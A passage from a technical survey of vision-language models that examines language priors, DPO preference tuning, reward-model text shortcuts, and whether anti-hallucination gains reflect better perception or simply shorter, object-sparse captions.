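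Both studies put the competing claim in the prompt. A model that accepts a false caption might still describe an uncaptioned photo correctly, so these experiments don't measure the language prior. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) do test the prior in *Believing Is Seeing*, using pictures such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of the expected parrot. They counted a picture only if the model favoured the expected answer without seeing the picture. The text term therefore always favoured the wrong answer, and the model could answer correctly only if the image term outweighed it. Across eleven open models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B, the answer was correct in 64 to 82 percent of cases.

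They also measured what tips the balance, by fitting

$$\log\frac{P(\text{image wins})}{P(\text{prior wins})}=a\log\tau-b\,\pi+c$$

where $\tau$ is the clarity of the image and $\pi$ is how strongly the model favours the expected answer without it. Both effects were clear in ten of the eleven models, and the effect of clarity also appeared in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Together they explained only 3 to 10 percent of the variation between cases in the open models, so the formula is a poor guide to any single answer.

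*When Modalities Conflict* (2025) describes a similar pattern for competing inputs. The more uncertain a model is about one input relative to the other, the less often it follows that input. The point at which it follows both equally often is not always where it is equally uncertain about them, so it may also be biased towards one. But some of what looks like a preference for text may be a reasonable response to an image that the model can't read well.

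Text inside the picture is a last complication. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) adds misleading text to photos and tests whether models can identify the country shown. The text dominated the answer in 37.7 percent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8 percent for GPT-4o mini. A model has to read the image to be misled in this way, so these "text-dominated" answers also rely on the image.

### A strong language model

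The most obvious cause of text dominance is that the language model has learned from far more text than images. Deng and colleagues make a theoretical version of this argument. If a model trains on $N$ text examples and $M$ examples with images, their upper bound on its loss includes the term $\frac{M}{N+M}\varepsilon$ for text examples and $\frac{N}{N+M}\varepsilon$ for image examples, where $\varepsilon$ measures how badly the two kinds of data fit together. With nine text examples for every image example, $\varepsilon$ has a weight of 0.1 in the text bound and 0.9 in the image bound.

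This is suggestive, but bounds on the loss don't determine which source a model follows in a conflict. The theorem also treats the data as one pool, whereas models like LLaVA-1.5 train on text first and images later. A larger language model also doesn't seem to increase reliance on text. In the LLaVA-NeXT family, the text preference ratio fell from 85.5 percent at 7 billion parameters to 74.4 percent at 13 billion and 67.6 percent at 34 billion.

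Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PostAlign*, tested whether hallucinations come from the language prior by removing the image and checking whether the same hallucinated words still appeared. Over 500 COCO images, the overlap was 89.2 percent, which they take as evidence that hallucinations come from linguistic bias and not from misreading the picture. But common words such as "person" or "table" would often recur anyway, so it would help to compare this figure with the overlap for correct words. The overlap also doesn't show that the image had no effect, because the image may have made the hallucinated words less likely, as in the earlier fork example.

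A strong prior makes the text term large before preference tuning begins. A few thousand preference pairs won't undo what a language model learned from its whole training corpus, but they can easily make "fork" less likely everywhere, and they might do more. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B on just 1,000 examples, which included questions with correct, wrong and irrelevant text. Its accuracy with wrong text rose from 28.7 to 71.3 percent, while its accuracy without added text fell from 79.5 to 77.5 percent. This was supervised fine-tuning, not preference tuning, and it taught the model when to distrust a caption, but it suggests that brief training can change which source a model follows if the examples require it. They warn that a model may learn to reject text indiscriminately if the mix has no text-only examples.

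### Image tokens with little usable signal

The language model may also lean on text because it gets too little information from the image tokens. *Unleashing the Intrinsic Visual Representation Capability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) points out that training rewards only the text output, so the visual side learns indirectly. It also reports that the representations of an image become more alike in deeper layers, which it interprets as a loss of visual information.

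Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, compared the average attention that text and image tokens receive. In the last two layers, a text token received 15.6 times as much as an image token in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 33.1 times as much in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The ratio is a little misleading because there are so many image tokens that, in Qwen, they still received 54.4 percent of all attention. Many of them seem to be redundant. On MMMU-Pro, a set of questions chosen to be hard to answer from text alone, LLaVA's accuracy was 33.2 percent with all its image tokens and 33.7 percent with only the most informative 10 percent. With a random 10 percent, it fell to 30.3 percent.

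They then sorted the questions by this attention ratio. In the fifth with the highest ratio, where LLaVA favoured text tokens most, removing the image cut accuracy from 30 to 10 percent. In the fifth with the lowest ratio, removing it raised accuracy from 15 to 20 percent. They conclude that the model pays too little attention to images when it needs them most. However, if reliance means an effect on the answer, the model relied on the image most when it paid relatively little attention to each image token. This is another reason not to treat attention as a measure of reliance.

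Experiments that change the image are more convincing. Vankadaru and DuTell blurred whole pictures and then restored only the object that contradicted the prior, such as the eagle. Restoring the object raised the share of image wins by 10 to 35 points in all nine models. Sharpening the object in a picture that was already clear didn't help. A weak visual signal can cause a model to rely on its prior, but that doesn't explain why models also do this with clear pictures.

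Image processing can matter as much as image quality. Lee and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL images prepared the way LLaVA's are, as 336 × 336 views, and compared how readily it accepted the same passage when presented as an image and as text. Its score moved from +9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9, without any change to its weights. The reverse swap barely affected LLaVA.

With the encoder and projector frozen, preference tuning can't change the image tokens, so it can do little about information missing from those tokens. DPO can still lower its loss by shifting the text term or by teaching the model to leave out objects when the image is unclear.

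### Instruction data that text can answer

Before preference tuning, a vision-language model learns to follow instructions from examples of images, questions and answers, and many of the answers can be guessed without the image. *VisNec* (2026) notes that the usual training loss doesn't distinguish examples that need the image from those a model could answer from its language prior. "What colour is the banana?" counts as much as a question about the colour of a car, even though a model can usually get the banana right without looking. As in the example of the 100 photos, most of the training signal for using the image then comes from the small number of examples where guessing fails.

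This cause has the most direct bearing on preference tuning, because preference pairs can have the same flaw. If the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones in a way that is visible in the text, such as naming fewer objects, a model can learn the preference without the image. The DPO loss then gives the image term less and less to do. Its gradient with respect to the margin is

$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial G_\theta}=\beta\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(G_\theta-G_{\text{ref}})\big)\big]$$

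and the text term and the image term share this factor. The part in square brackets starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows, whichever term is responsible. With β = 0.1, the margin has to grow by about 29 before the bracket falls to 0.05. That is an enormous change for a one-word answer, but over a caption of 100 tokens it is only about 0.3 per token. Crowding out is therefore more plausible when tuning uses long descriptions, as most anti-hallucination methods do.

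This also means that the preference pairs matter more than the amount of tuning. If the text gives no hint about which response is better, a model has to use the image to learn a preference that holds for new examples. Several methods try to build such pairs or add a loss that compares images.

### The same model before and after preference tuning

Giving the same model a conflict test before and after preference tuning would show directly whether the tuning corrects this imbalance. There seems to be no published test like this for ordinary anti-hallucination tuning, either on LLaVA-1.5-7B or on a newer model.

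The closest is an experiment by Lee and colleagues on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They built 1,834 preference pairs from questions with a false passage shown as an image. The chosen response was the true answer, and the rejected one was the answer in the image. After DPO, they repeated the test with two conflicting passages:

| Order of the passages | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Image first | −68.9 | −88.1 |
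| Text first | +68.5 | +65.6 |

The model moved towards the text in both orders, but much more when the image came first. Averaged over the two orders, the share of cases in which it followed the image fell from 41.1 to 38.2 percent. This shows that DPO can make a model rely less on an image, but these pairs rewarded the model for doing so. Anti-hallucination pairs normally reward the response that fits the image better, so the result is little evidence of how they would affect the model.

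In the same study, supervised fine-tuning had a more selective effect. The model followed false passages in images less often (83.3 percent, down from 92.9) and true ones slightly more often (83.9 percent, up from 80.4). That training also included image–claim pairs that contradicted each other, so the difference may come from the data rather than the training method.

Vankadaru and DuTell also tested some models at several stages of training. MiMo-VL-7B was more likely to follow the image when the image was clearer and less likely when its prior was stronger, both after supervised fine-tuning and after the reinforcement learning that followed. The same was true of InternVL3.5-8B at four training stages. Later training did not reverse either effect, but it could still have greatly changed how often the models followed the image.

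## Whether preference training needs the images at all

If the text of two responses is enough to tell which one people preferred, a model should be able to learn much of that preference with the images removed from training. Wang and colleagues found this in the MDPO paper of June 2024. Their experiment can't support the stronger claim that preference-tuned models ignore images, though later papers often cite it as evidence for that claim.

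### The argument for unconditional preference

The argument runs as follows:

1. The DPO loss rewards growth in the text term and in the image term equally.
2. In existing preference data, chosen responses often differ from rejected ones in ways that a reader could detect without the picture.
3. Training can therefore lower the loss through the text term alone, which gives the model an unconditional preference.

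The claim about the loss is a matter of algebra, but the claim about the data needs evidence. The best comes from Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*. They trained reward models, based on InternVL2-8B, on three preference datasets: POVID, RLHF-V and VLFeedback, a larger collection in which GPT-4V rated four responses to each prompt. They removed the images from training, from testing, or from both, and measured how often each reward model picked the preferred response in new pairs from the same dataset:

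| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| No | Yes | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

The reward model was right 85.5 percent of the time on RLHF-V with no images at any point, 1.5 points below the version that had them throughout. Guessing would score 50 percent.

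Length explains some of this. The chosen response is the longer one in 67.8 percent of RLHF-V pairs but in only 31.5 percent of POVID pairs. But when Li and colleagues balanced the test pairs by length, text-only accuracy fell only slightly. In POVID, the errors inserted into rejected responses often describe things the question didn't ask about, so a model can learn to reject unrequested detail whether or not it is true.

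A rough calculation shows how far text alone could lower the DPO loss. If a model is equally confident about every pair and picks the right response with frequency $a$, the lowest average loss it can reach is

$$-a\log a-(1-a)\log(1-a)$$

For RLHF-V, this loss is 0.414 without images and 0.386 with them. The loss starts at 0.693, so text alone could account for about 91 percent of the reduction. The exact figure means little, because real models are more confident about some pairs than others and can memorise training pairs. Still, DPO can clearly learn a lot from these pairs without the images.

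This shows only that training *can* lower the loss through the text term. A model trained with the images might use both the image and the text, and only an experiment can show what it does.

### Training with the images removed

Wang and colleagues used Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small model that combines the vision encoder SigLIP with the language model Phi-2. Their 10,000 preference pairs came from the data behind a model called Silkie, which is the VLFeedback collection. They ran DPO once with the images and once without. In the run without images, the loss for one pair becomes

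$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

which contains nothing but text terms. Any change in the image term is a side effect of changing weights that the model also uses when it has an image.

They then tested both models with images on MMHal-Bench. The base model scored 2.11 out of 6, and ordinary DPO raised this to 2.28. The model trained without images did about as well as ordinary DPO, or slightly better.

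So the images were not necessary for that gain, but the gain was only 0.17 points. Over 96 questions, that is about 16 points in total. If scores vary between questions with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the average is about 0.2, which is larger than the whole improvement. (Testing both models on the same questions reduces this error somewhat.)

On the 12 questions about the environment in a picture, ordinary DPO raised the average score from 2.25 to 4.25, but the average for the other seven question types combined fell from 2.10 to 2.00. It is hard to tell from these results whether DPO made too little use of the images or the model learned very little in this run that MMHal-Bench measures.

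The comparison also covers only one model and one benchmark. On AMBER, ordinary DPO cut the share of Bunny's responses with a hallucination from 64.9 to 58.9 percent. Testing whether training without images does the same would be useful. LLaVA-1.5-7B would have been a poor second model to test with these pairs, because ordinary DPO slightly lowered its MMHal-Bench score, from 2.19 to 2.14.

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on a newer model, or with a DPO recipe that produces a large gain. Chen and Li (2026) report such a recipe in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, where they tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on different amounts of VLFeedback data. With ordinary DPO, the MMHal-Bench score rose from 2.25 after 1,000 pairs to 2.68 after 10,000 and 2.80 after 30,000. The share of Object HalBench responses with a hallucination fell from 56.0 to 42.4 and then 33.5 percent. Repeating the 30,000-pair run without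 the images would be a much better test of whether DPO needs them.

DPO improved with more multimodal data in these results, which counts against another claim in the MDPO paper, that DPO neglects the images and so doesn't improve with more of this data. But the improvement isn't evidence that the model used the images, since more pairs also make text patterns easier to learn.

Some preference tuning without images is normal practice. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the DPO stage for that model family used image–text and text-only data, with the vision encoder frozen.

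### Images in training and images in use

Wang and colleagues write that DPO may make a model more likely to ignore the image, which is a stronger claim than their comparison supports. Their examples are answers in which the tuned Bunny accepts a false statement in the question. But on the 12 MMHal-Bench questions with false premises, both models did badly, and the base model did worse, scoring 0.83 to the DPO model's 1.50.

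The MDPO experiment removed images from training but kept them in the test, so it doesn't measure how much the tuned model relies on an image. Later papers have still repeated the stronger claim. *Same Semantics, Different Paths* (2026), for example, cites MDPO as showing that models may ignore visual input and rely mainly on text.

A model trained without images may still need them at test time, because it can learn skills from text that are useful only when it has a picture. Suppose it has to find the missing side of a right triangle in a diagram. It must read the other two lengths from the diagram and then apply Pythagoras's theorem. Training without images can improve its use of the theorem, but it still needs the diagram to get the lengths.

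Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, found this pattern on geometry problems. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B using RL with verifiable rewards, in which a correct final answer earns the reward. Four versions of the training differed only in what accompanied the question. Without any of this training, the model answered 17.5 percent of the test questions correctly with images and 6.8 percent without. The gains over those scores, in percentage points, were:

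| Input during training | Gain when tested with images | Gain when tested without images |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 23.8 | 3.6 |
| Text derived from the images | 17.1 | 3.7 |
| No image | 13.7 | 4.4 |
| Plain grey canvas | 12.5 | 3.2 |

Training without images produced more than half of the normal gain, but most of that gain disappeared when the models were tested without images. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training with grey canvases instead of images produced 78 percent of the normal gain. Better answer formatting does not explain all of the improvement, because training without images still produced just over half of the normal gain on the 497 questions where the original 3B model already gave a readable answer.

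In an even clearer case, Mistral trained its Magistral models with reinforcement learning on text alone, and their accuracy on MMMU-Pro-Vision rose by 12 points to 52.1 percent (*Magistral*, 2025). That benchmark puts the question inside the image, so a model has to read the image to know the question. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning on text also improved scores on perception tests. In answers that became correct after this training, the model more often rechecked its first reading of the image, which may partly explain the improvement.

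These results show that a model trained successfully without images doesn't necessarily ignore them. They don't show that DPO-tuned models use images. Geometry training can teach a model what to do with lengths once it has read them from an image, but a habit such as naming fewer objects requires no image during training or use.

How much a model can learn without images also depends on how much the training text reveals. *SeePhys Pro* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on physics problems without images helped less as the researchers deleted more of the text. Ye and colleagues built a task that is almost impossible without the image. For instance, the model must give the x-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot, and the question doesn't name the point. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered only 0.3 percent of the training questions correctly without images.

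On this task, 30 steps of training with real images raised accuracy on new, more crowded plots from 42.5 to 74.0 percent, and 100 steps raised it to 87.5 percent. Each of four 30-step runs with grey canvases produced essentially no gain. In another test, the real images came with a caption that answered the question, so the model didn't need the images to earn the reward. With the same reward, the gain fell by almost two thirds.

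The same reasoning should apply to preference pairs, although the earlier training did not use DPO. In nearly all POVID pairs, a model can tell the preferred response from the rejected one by the text alone, so it has little need to learn from the images. It would have to learn from them if the text gave no clue about which response was preferred.

### How DPO changes the text-only probabilities

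Chen and Li took a more direct approach and tracked what DPO does to a response's probability with and without the image. For a response $y$, they measured

$$R(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,m)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,m)$$

$$B(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

$R$ is the gain in log-probability with the image, and $B$ is the gain without it. When they tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on RLHF-V, $B$ rose faster than $R$ for the chosen responses. Subtracting one from the other shows what this means:

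$$R(y)-B(y)=\ell_\theta(y;m,x)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(y;m,x)$$

The right-hand side is the change in the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much the image raises the probability of a response. If tuning doubles the probability of a chosen response with the image and triples it without, the ratio falls by log 3 − log 2 ≈ 0.41, so the image raises the response's probability by less than before.

Chen and Li conclude that preference learning can make language bias worse. This is the most direct evidence for the unconditional-preference argument, but it doesn't settle what happened to the image term, which also depends on the rejected response:

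$$\Delta\text{image term}=[R(y_w)-B(y_w)]-[R(y_l)-B(y_l)]$$

If the image's effect on the rejected response fell by even more, the image term went up.

The text-only probability could also rise quickly without the model relying less on the image. A detailed description of a particular photo is very unlikely without the photo, so its probability has a lot of room to rise as the model learns the typical phrasing of the chosen responses. This measurement also used a version of DPO with an extra loss term that pushes up the probability of the chosen response, so plain DPO might behave differently.

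Human checks of the captions support a similar conclusion. Three annotators looked for errors in descriptions of 100 COCO images. DPO reduced mentions of non-existent objects but increased nearly every other kind of error, a group that includes wrong attributes, numbers and spatial relations. Chen and Li suggest that the model imitated the wording of the preference data instead of learning to read images better. That is plausible, but they counted errors per description, so a model could also make more of these errors by writing more about each object.

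A comparison of internal states is less informative. Feng and colleagues took 200 samples, a mix of original images and images with important content removed, and plotted the model's last-token representation of each. The two groups largely overlapped in a base LLaVA model and still did after DPO. But groups can overlap even if removing content moves each image's representation a long way.

### Contextual Preference Gain

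Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, proposed a measure that could answer the question properly. Contextual Preference Gain (CPG) is the amount by which tuning strengthens a preference with some context, minus the amount by which it does so without that context. If $c$ is the full input and $c'$ is the input with something removed, then in terms of the margin $G$

$$\text{CPG}(c,c')=\beta\,[G_\theta(c)-G_{\text{ref}}(c)]-\beta\,[G_\theta(c')-G_{\text{ref}}(c')]$$

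If $c'$ lacks only the image, the text terms cancel and CPG equals β times the change in the image term. With β = 0.1, CPG would be 0 for Model A in the earlier fork example and 0.2 for Model B, so it would distinguish two models that have the same DPO loss.

In their main test, however, Ko and colleagues kept the image and removed a caption. Each of their examples has an image, a question and this extra caption, which gives correct information about the image. They tuned Qwen2-VL-2B with DPO and two variants, SimPO (which needs no reference model) and RDPO (which corrects for length). CPG values for 2,000 training examples clustered near zero for all three methods. Among several models, those with a higher CPG tended to have lower hallucination rates on both Object HalBench and AMBER. Ko and colleagues conclude that existing methods are "context-blind".

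That conclusion is too strong even for captions. CPG measures a change from the reference model, so a value of zero means that tuning did not change the caption's influence on the preference. The model may have used the caption heavily both before and after tuning. A caption also mostly repeats what the image shows, so it may add little when the image is present. Even a small CPG can reflect a substantial change. If β is 0.1, a CPG of 0.1 means that the context made the odds between the two responses about 2.7 times more favourable, relative to the reference model.

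CPG correlates with hallucination, but most of the improvement in the paper's own results came without a higher CPG. C-DPO, which is DPO with the extra caption in the prompt, cut the hallucination rate of Qwen2-VL-2B's responses on Object HalBench from 16.1 to 2.5 percent, even though CPG stayed near or below zero throughout training. The paper's own method, which trains the model to increase CPG, lowered the rate only a little further, to 1.6 percent.

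The supplementary tests do involve the image, but as part of the training. Instead of contrasting inputs with and without the caption, Ko and colleagues contrasted the normal image with a noisy one or with none:

| Training of Qwen2-VL-2B | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination | AMBER, responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| C-DPO, no contrast | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Contrast: caption removed | 1.6% | 16.1% |
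| Contrast: noisy image | 1.7% | 18.1% |
| Contrast: image removed | 1.6% | 18.2% |

On AMBER, both image contrasts did slightly worse than no contrast. These tests measured hallucination rates, not CPG, so they don't show whether ordinary DPO changes the effect of the image. Testing that would require only the same formula and a second set of inputs with the images removed.

### Text shortcuts in reward models

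Li and colleagues found that reward models take the same shortcuts, even though the reward model in RLHF could in principle check responses against the image where DPO does not. Reward models trained with images lost only 2.8 points of accuracy on average when tested without them.

When each reward model was tested on the two datasets it wasn't trained on, average accuracy fell from 91.4 to 68.1 percent. The model trained on POVID, which had been perfect on its own dataset, scored 47.8 percent on RLHF-V, slightly worse than guessing. A model trained on 3,000 VLFeedback prompts transferred about as well as one trained on 79,000, so more data was not the main remedy. Versions of the POVID model with 2 and 4 billion parameters also did poorly on RLHF-V.

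To find out whether text shortcuts were responsible, they trained a text-only reward model on the same data and split the unfamiliar pairs by whether it got them right. They then tested the ordinary reward model, with images, on both groups. It was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong, with a range of 14.2 to 57.5 points. A reward model that judged mainly by the image should have a much smaller gap. But some of these pairs may be harder, so the gap probably overstates how much of the failure comes from text shortcuts.

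Their remedy gives more weight to pairs that text can't settle. If $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the text-only model's loss on a pair and $\mathcal{L}$ is that of the model with images, the weight is

$$w=\frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L}+\mathcal{L}_t}$$

For example, a pair gets a weight of 0.8 when the two models' losses are 1.2 and 0.3, and 0.5 when their losses are equal. Weighting pairs this way raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1 to 78.5 percent but lowered it by 1.2 points on familiar ones.

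They also used such reward models to choose responses. InternVL2-8B wrote 64 answers to each question, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. With the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V, the score on a hallucination test, a version of MMHal-Bench whose judge also sees the image, improved from 3.26 to 3.55. But the score on MM-Vet, a broader test of visual abilities, fell from 43.4 to 39.9. With the reweighted version, both scores improved, to 3.61 and 44.5.

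## Whether tuned models see better or mention less

If a model can learn most of a preference from the text, naming fewer objects is one of the easiest habits for it to pick up. This can lower CHAIRi even if the model sees no better, so a fair test of preference tuning should compare the tuned model with a base model that also names fewer objects.

Lee ran this comparison in November 2026 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and four public versions of it, tuned with RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO, CSR and HA-DPO. All four hallucinate less than the base model, but they also name fewer of the objects in the picture. Lee made the base model stop writing earlier, so that it named the same share of those objects as each tuned model, and then compared their hallucination rates.

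### Making the base model stop earlier

A language model ends a response by choosing a special end-of-sequence (EOS) token. At every step it gives each possible token a score, and under greedy decoding it always writes the token with the highest score. Adding a constant $b$ to the EOS score makes the model stop sooner. The caption ends at the first step where

$$\log\pi(\text{EOS})+b\;\ge\;\max_{v\neq\text{EOS}}\log\pi(v)$$

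Suppose the base model has written "A knife lies on the table beside a cup." It gives the most likely next word a probability of 0.6 and the EOS token 0.05. The gap in log-probability is log(0.6/0.05) ≈ 2.48, so the model continues with a sentence about a fork that isn't in the image. Adding a bias of 2.5 to the EOS logit makes it stop instead. CHAIRi drops from 20 percent to 0 and recall stays at 60 percent, although the model's perception of the image hasn't changed.

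The trick works because hallucinated objects tend to appear late in a caption, a pattern that earlier work had already used in training. *Less is More* (2024) removed the 20 percent of instruction data that most weakened a model's ability to end its response, which cut hallucinations by about 23 percent. Removing the least harmful data instead nearly doubled the length of the model's responses, even though the training texts were about as long as before.

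The bias doesn't change the text before the cut, so each shortened caption is just the beginning of the original. One pass over the images is therefore enough to calculate the result for every positive $b$. Plotting CHAIRi against recall for all these values of $b$ gives the base model's stopping curve, $S_0(r)$, which is its hallucination rate when it stops early enough to have recall $r$. To avoid overfitting the bias to particular images, Lee chose it on a random half of the images, measured the result on the other half, and repeated this over several splits.

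If $H_0$ and $H$ are the hallucination rates of the base and tuned models, and $R$ is the tuned model's recall, then

$$\Delta_{\text{raw}}=H_0-H,\qquad \Delta_S=S_0(R)-H,\qquad s=1-\frac{\Delta_S}{\Delta_{\text{raw}}}$$

$\Delta_{\text{raw}}$ is the gain papers normally report, $\Delta_S$ is the gain that remains at equal recall, and $s$ is the share of $\Delta_{\text{raw}}$ that early stopping reproduces.

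### Hallucination rates at equal recall

On 500 COCO images, RLAIF-V lowered CHAIRi from 14.39 to 3.39, an improvement of 10.99 points before rounding. Recall also fell, from 80.5 to 68.4 percent. When the base model stopped early enough to match the RLAIF-V model's recall, its CHAIRi was about 7.6, still 4.25 points worse than the tuned model's. Early stopping therefore reproduced 1 − 4.25/10.99 ≈ 61 percent of the improvement, with a 95 percent interval of 48 to 74 percent.

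| Model | CHAIRi | Recall | Gain over base | Gain left at equal recall | Share reproduced by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (base) | 14.39 | 80.5% | – | – | – |
| RLAIF-V | 3.39 | 68.4% | 10.99 | 4.25 | 61% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.90 | 65.1% | 10.49 | 2.39 | 77% |
| CSR | 5.49 | 66.0% | 8.90 | 1.28 | 86% |
| HA-DPO | 12.07 | 76.2% | 2.32 | −1.49 | unstable |

RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO look almost equally good on raw CHAIRi, but the gain that remains at equal recall is nearly twice as large for RLAIF-V. For CSR, the interval for the remaining gain just includes zero. HA-DPO improved CHAIRi so little that calculating a share of its gain is meaningless, and its remaining gain could be positive or negative.

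Lee repeated the analysis on 500 other COCO images. Early stopping reproduced 58 percent of the gain for RLAIF-V, 61 percent for CHAIR-DPO and 74 percent for CSR, and this time all three had a clear gain left over (4.99, 4.61 and 2.46 points). RLAIF-V's advantage over CHAIR-DPO mostly disappeared, so the exact shares are only rough.

On AMBER, the figure for RLAIF-V is very different. Its CHAIR score fell from 7.50 to 3.04, while the share of real objects it mentioned fell by only 1.8 points, to 50.0 percent. Stopping the base model slightly earlier, so that it mentions the same share, reproduces only 20 percent of the improvement in CHAIR. The corresponding figures are 64 percent for CHAIR-DPO and 103 percent for CSR. CSR's figure is above 100 percent because the base model hallucinated slightly less than CSR when both mentioned the same share of real objects.

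Coverage also fell in models other than these four releases. Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, trained their own versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO and with variants that account for the severity of each error. The AMBER CHAIR score fell from 7.7 to between 5.2 and 5.6, and coverage fell from 51.7 to between 49.6 and 50.4 percent. But tuning doesn't always reduce coverage. Lee also tested POVID, which slightly raised recall, from 80.5 to 81.4 percent, but lowered CHAIRi by only 0.72 points and raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 47.2 to 58.0 percent.

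### Why equal length is not enough

Comparing captions of equal length is simpler but misses most of this effect. When Lee used the EOS bias to match the number of words instead of recall, early stopping reproduced 22 percent of CSR's gain on the first COCO set, 14 percent of CHAIR-DPO's and none of RLAIF-V's. RLAIF-V's captions are slightly longer than the base model's, so matching their length required no early stopping.

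The tuned models write long captions that mention few objects. At equal recall, CHAIR-DPO's captions average 78 words, while the shortened base captions average 48. The extra words may describe colours, positions or the mood of a scene, or repeat objects already mentioned, none of which raises object recall.

Length matters more when tuning makes captions much shorter. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) trained a small part of LLaVA-1.5-7B with a DPO-style loss and penalized poorly supported object words during decoding. The chosen responses were COCO's short human captions, and the model's captions shrank from 61 to 30 words. CHAIRi fell from 15.6 to 9.6 percent, and recall fell from 78 to 70 percent.

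They then gave both models the same maximum length. With a limit of 128 tokens, CHAIRi was 17.9 percent for the base model and 9.2 percent for the tuned one, which they take as evidence that the gain isn't purely an effect of truncation. But the tuned model still wrote only 44 words, compared with the base model's 84. A fairer comparison is with the base model at a limit of 64 tokens, where it wrote 50 words and had a CHAIRi of 10.7 percent. The gain is then 1.5 points instead of 8.8, so most of the apparent gain at the longer limit is associated with caption length.

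### What happens when tuned models write more

Early stopping reproduces much of the improvement in CHAIRi, but the tuned models don't simply stop early. If they did, making them continue should bring the missing objects back. Lee tested this by lowering the EOS score by up to 10, counting only settings where fewer than 5 percent of captions reached the length limit.

At best, RLAIF-V recovered 2 percent of its lost recall on COCO, CHAIR-DPO 9 percent and CSR 4 percent. CHAIR-DPO's captions grew from 78 to 117 words, but the average number of different objects they named rose only from 2.06 to 2.13. For all three models, 94 to 96 percent of the added object mentions repeated something already in the caption. One RLAIF-V caption that had already named the people and the cake went on to describe a bride and groom enjoying their cake. These three models recovered more on AMBER (17, 24 and 8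 percent). HA-DPO, which had lost only 4.5 points of recall, recovered 58 percent of that loss on COCO.

The base model's captions of the same images named 47 to 48 percent of the real objects that the three models with large losses had missed, so many of those objects were visible enough for the base model to name. Preference tuning therefore changed which objects the models mentioned, and the change persisted when the captions could be longer.

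The tuned models mostly dropped objects that the base model mentions late. Lee divided the objects in each base caption into thirds by order of first mention. The three tuned models omitted 3 to 7 percent of the real objects in the first third but 36 to 51 percent of those in the last. This helps explain why early stopping gives such similar scores. But once Lee accounted for how far into the caption an object came, the objects that tuning removed and those that early stopping removed overlapped no more than expected by chance.

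Adding the missing objects back showed how much of the gain depended on leaving them out. Lee added a sentence to the tuned model's caption for each object that only the base model had named with enough confidence. On the second COCO set, this raised CHAIR-DPO's recall from 64.6 to 79.5 percent, close to the base model's 80.1, but it also raised the share of distinct objects that were hallucinated from 7.6 to 25.0 percent, compared with 26.9 percent for the base model. RLAIF-V kept more of its advantage, with 21.6 percent of objects hallucinated and a recall of 79.2 percent. Only 41 to 45 percent of the objects added to these three models' captions were in the picture.

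### Whether fewer errors make up for the omissions

At equal recall, one can compare two models without deciding how bad an omission is. To compare them as they are, one has to weigh false objects against missing ones. The usual way is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Lee defined precision as the share of distinct named objects that are actually in the image. The base model has a precision of 73.6 percent and a recall of 80.5 percent, for an F1 of 76.9. RLAIF-V has a precision of 92.6 percent and a recall of 68.4 percent, for an F1 of 78.7. Its precision is 19 points higher than the base model's, but its lower recall cancels most of the benefit, and the 95 percent interval for the difference in F1 just includes zero.

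None of the other three models had a clear gain either. CHAIR-DPO scored 76.5, CSR 75.7 and HA-DPO 77.3. On the second set of images, CSR was clearly worse than the base model, by 2.0 points. On AMBER, a similar score did not change for RLAIF-V and was lower for the other three.

A model that had become much better at telling real objects from false ones should be able to improve precision without losing so much recall. But F1 is only one way to weigh precision against recall, and a user who would rather miss a fork than be told about one that isn't there has good reason to prefer RLAIF-V. The change in F1 also depends on whether repeated mentions count. If precision is 100 minus CHAIRi, which counts every mention, F1 falls by 2.9 points for RLAIF-V and by more than 5 points for CHAIR-DPO and CSR.

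### Saying "no" more often

POPE asks yes/no questions, so there is no caption to cut short. A cautious model can instead answer "yes" less often. To test for this, Lee took the base model's log-odds of "yes" over "no" and shifted them by the same amount on every question, so that it answered "yes" as often as the tuned model. In terms of the margin $G$ between the two answers, the shift gives

$$G_{\text{shifted}}(m)=G_{\text{base}}(m)+c$$

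for every image $m$. This moves only the text term, so the image has exactly as much effect on the margin as before.

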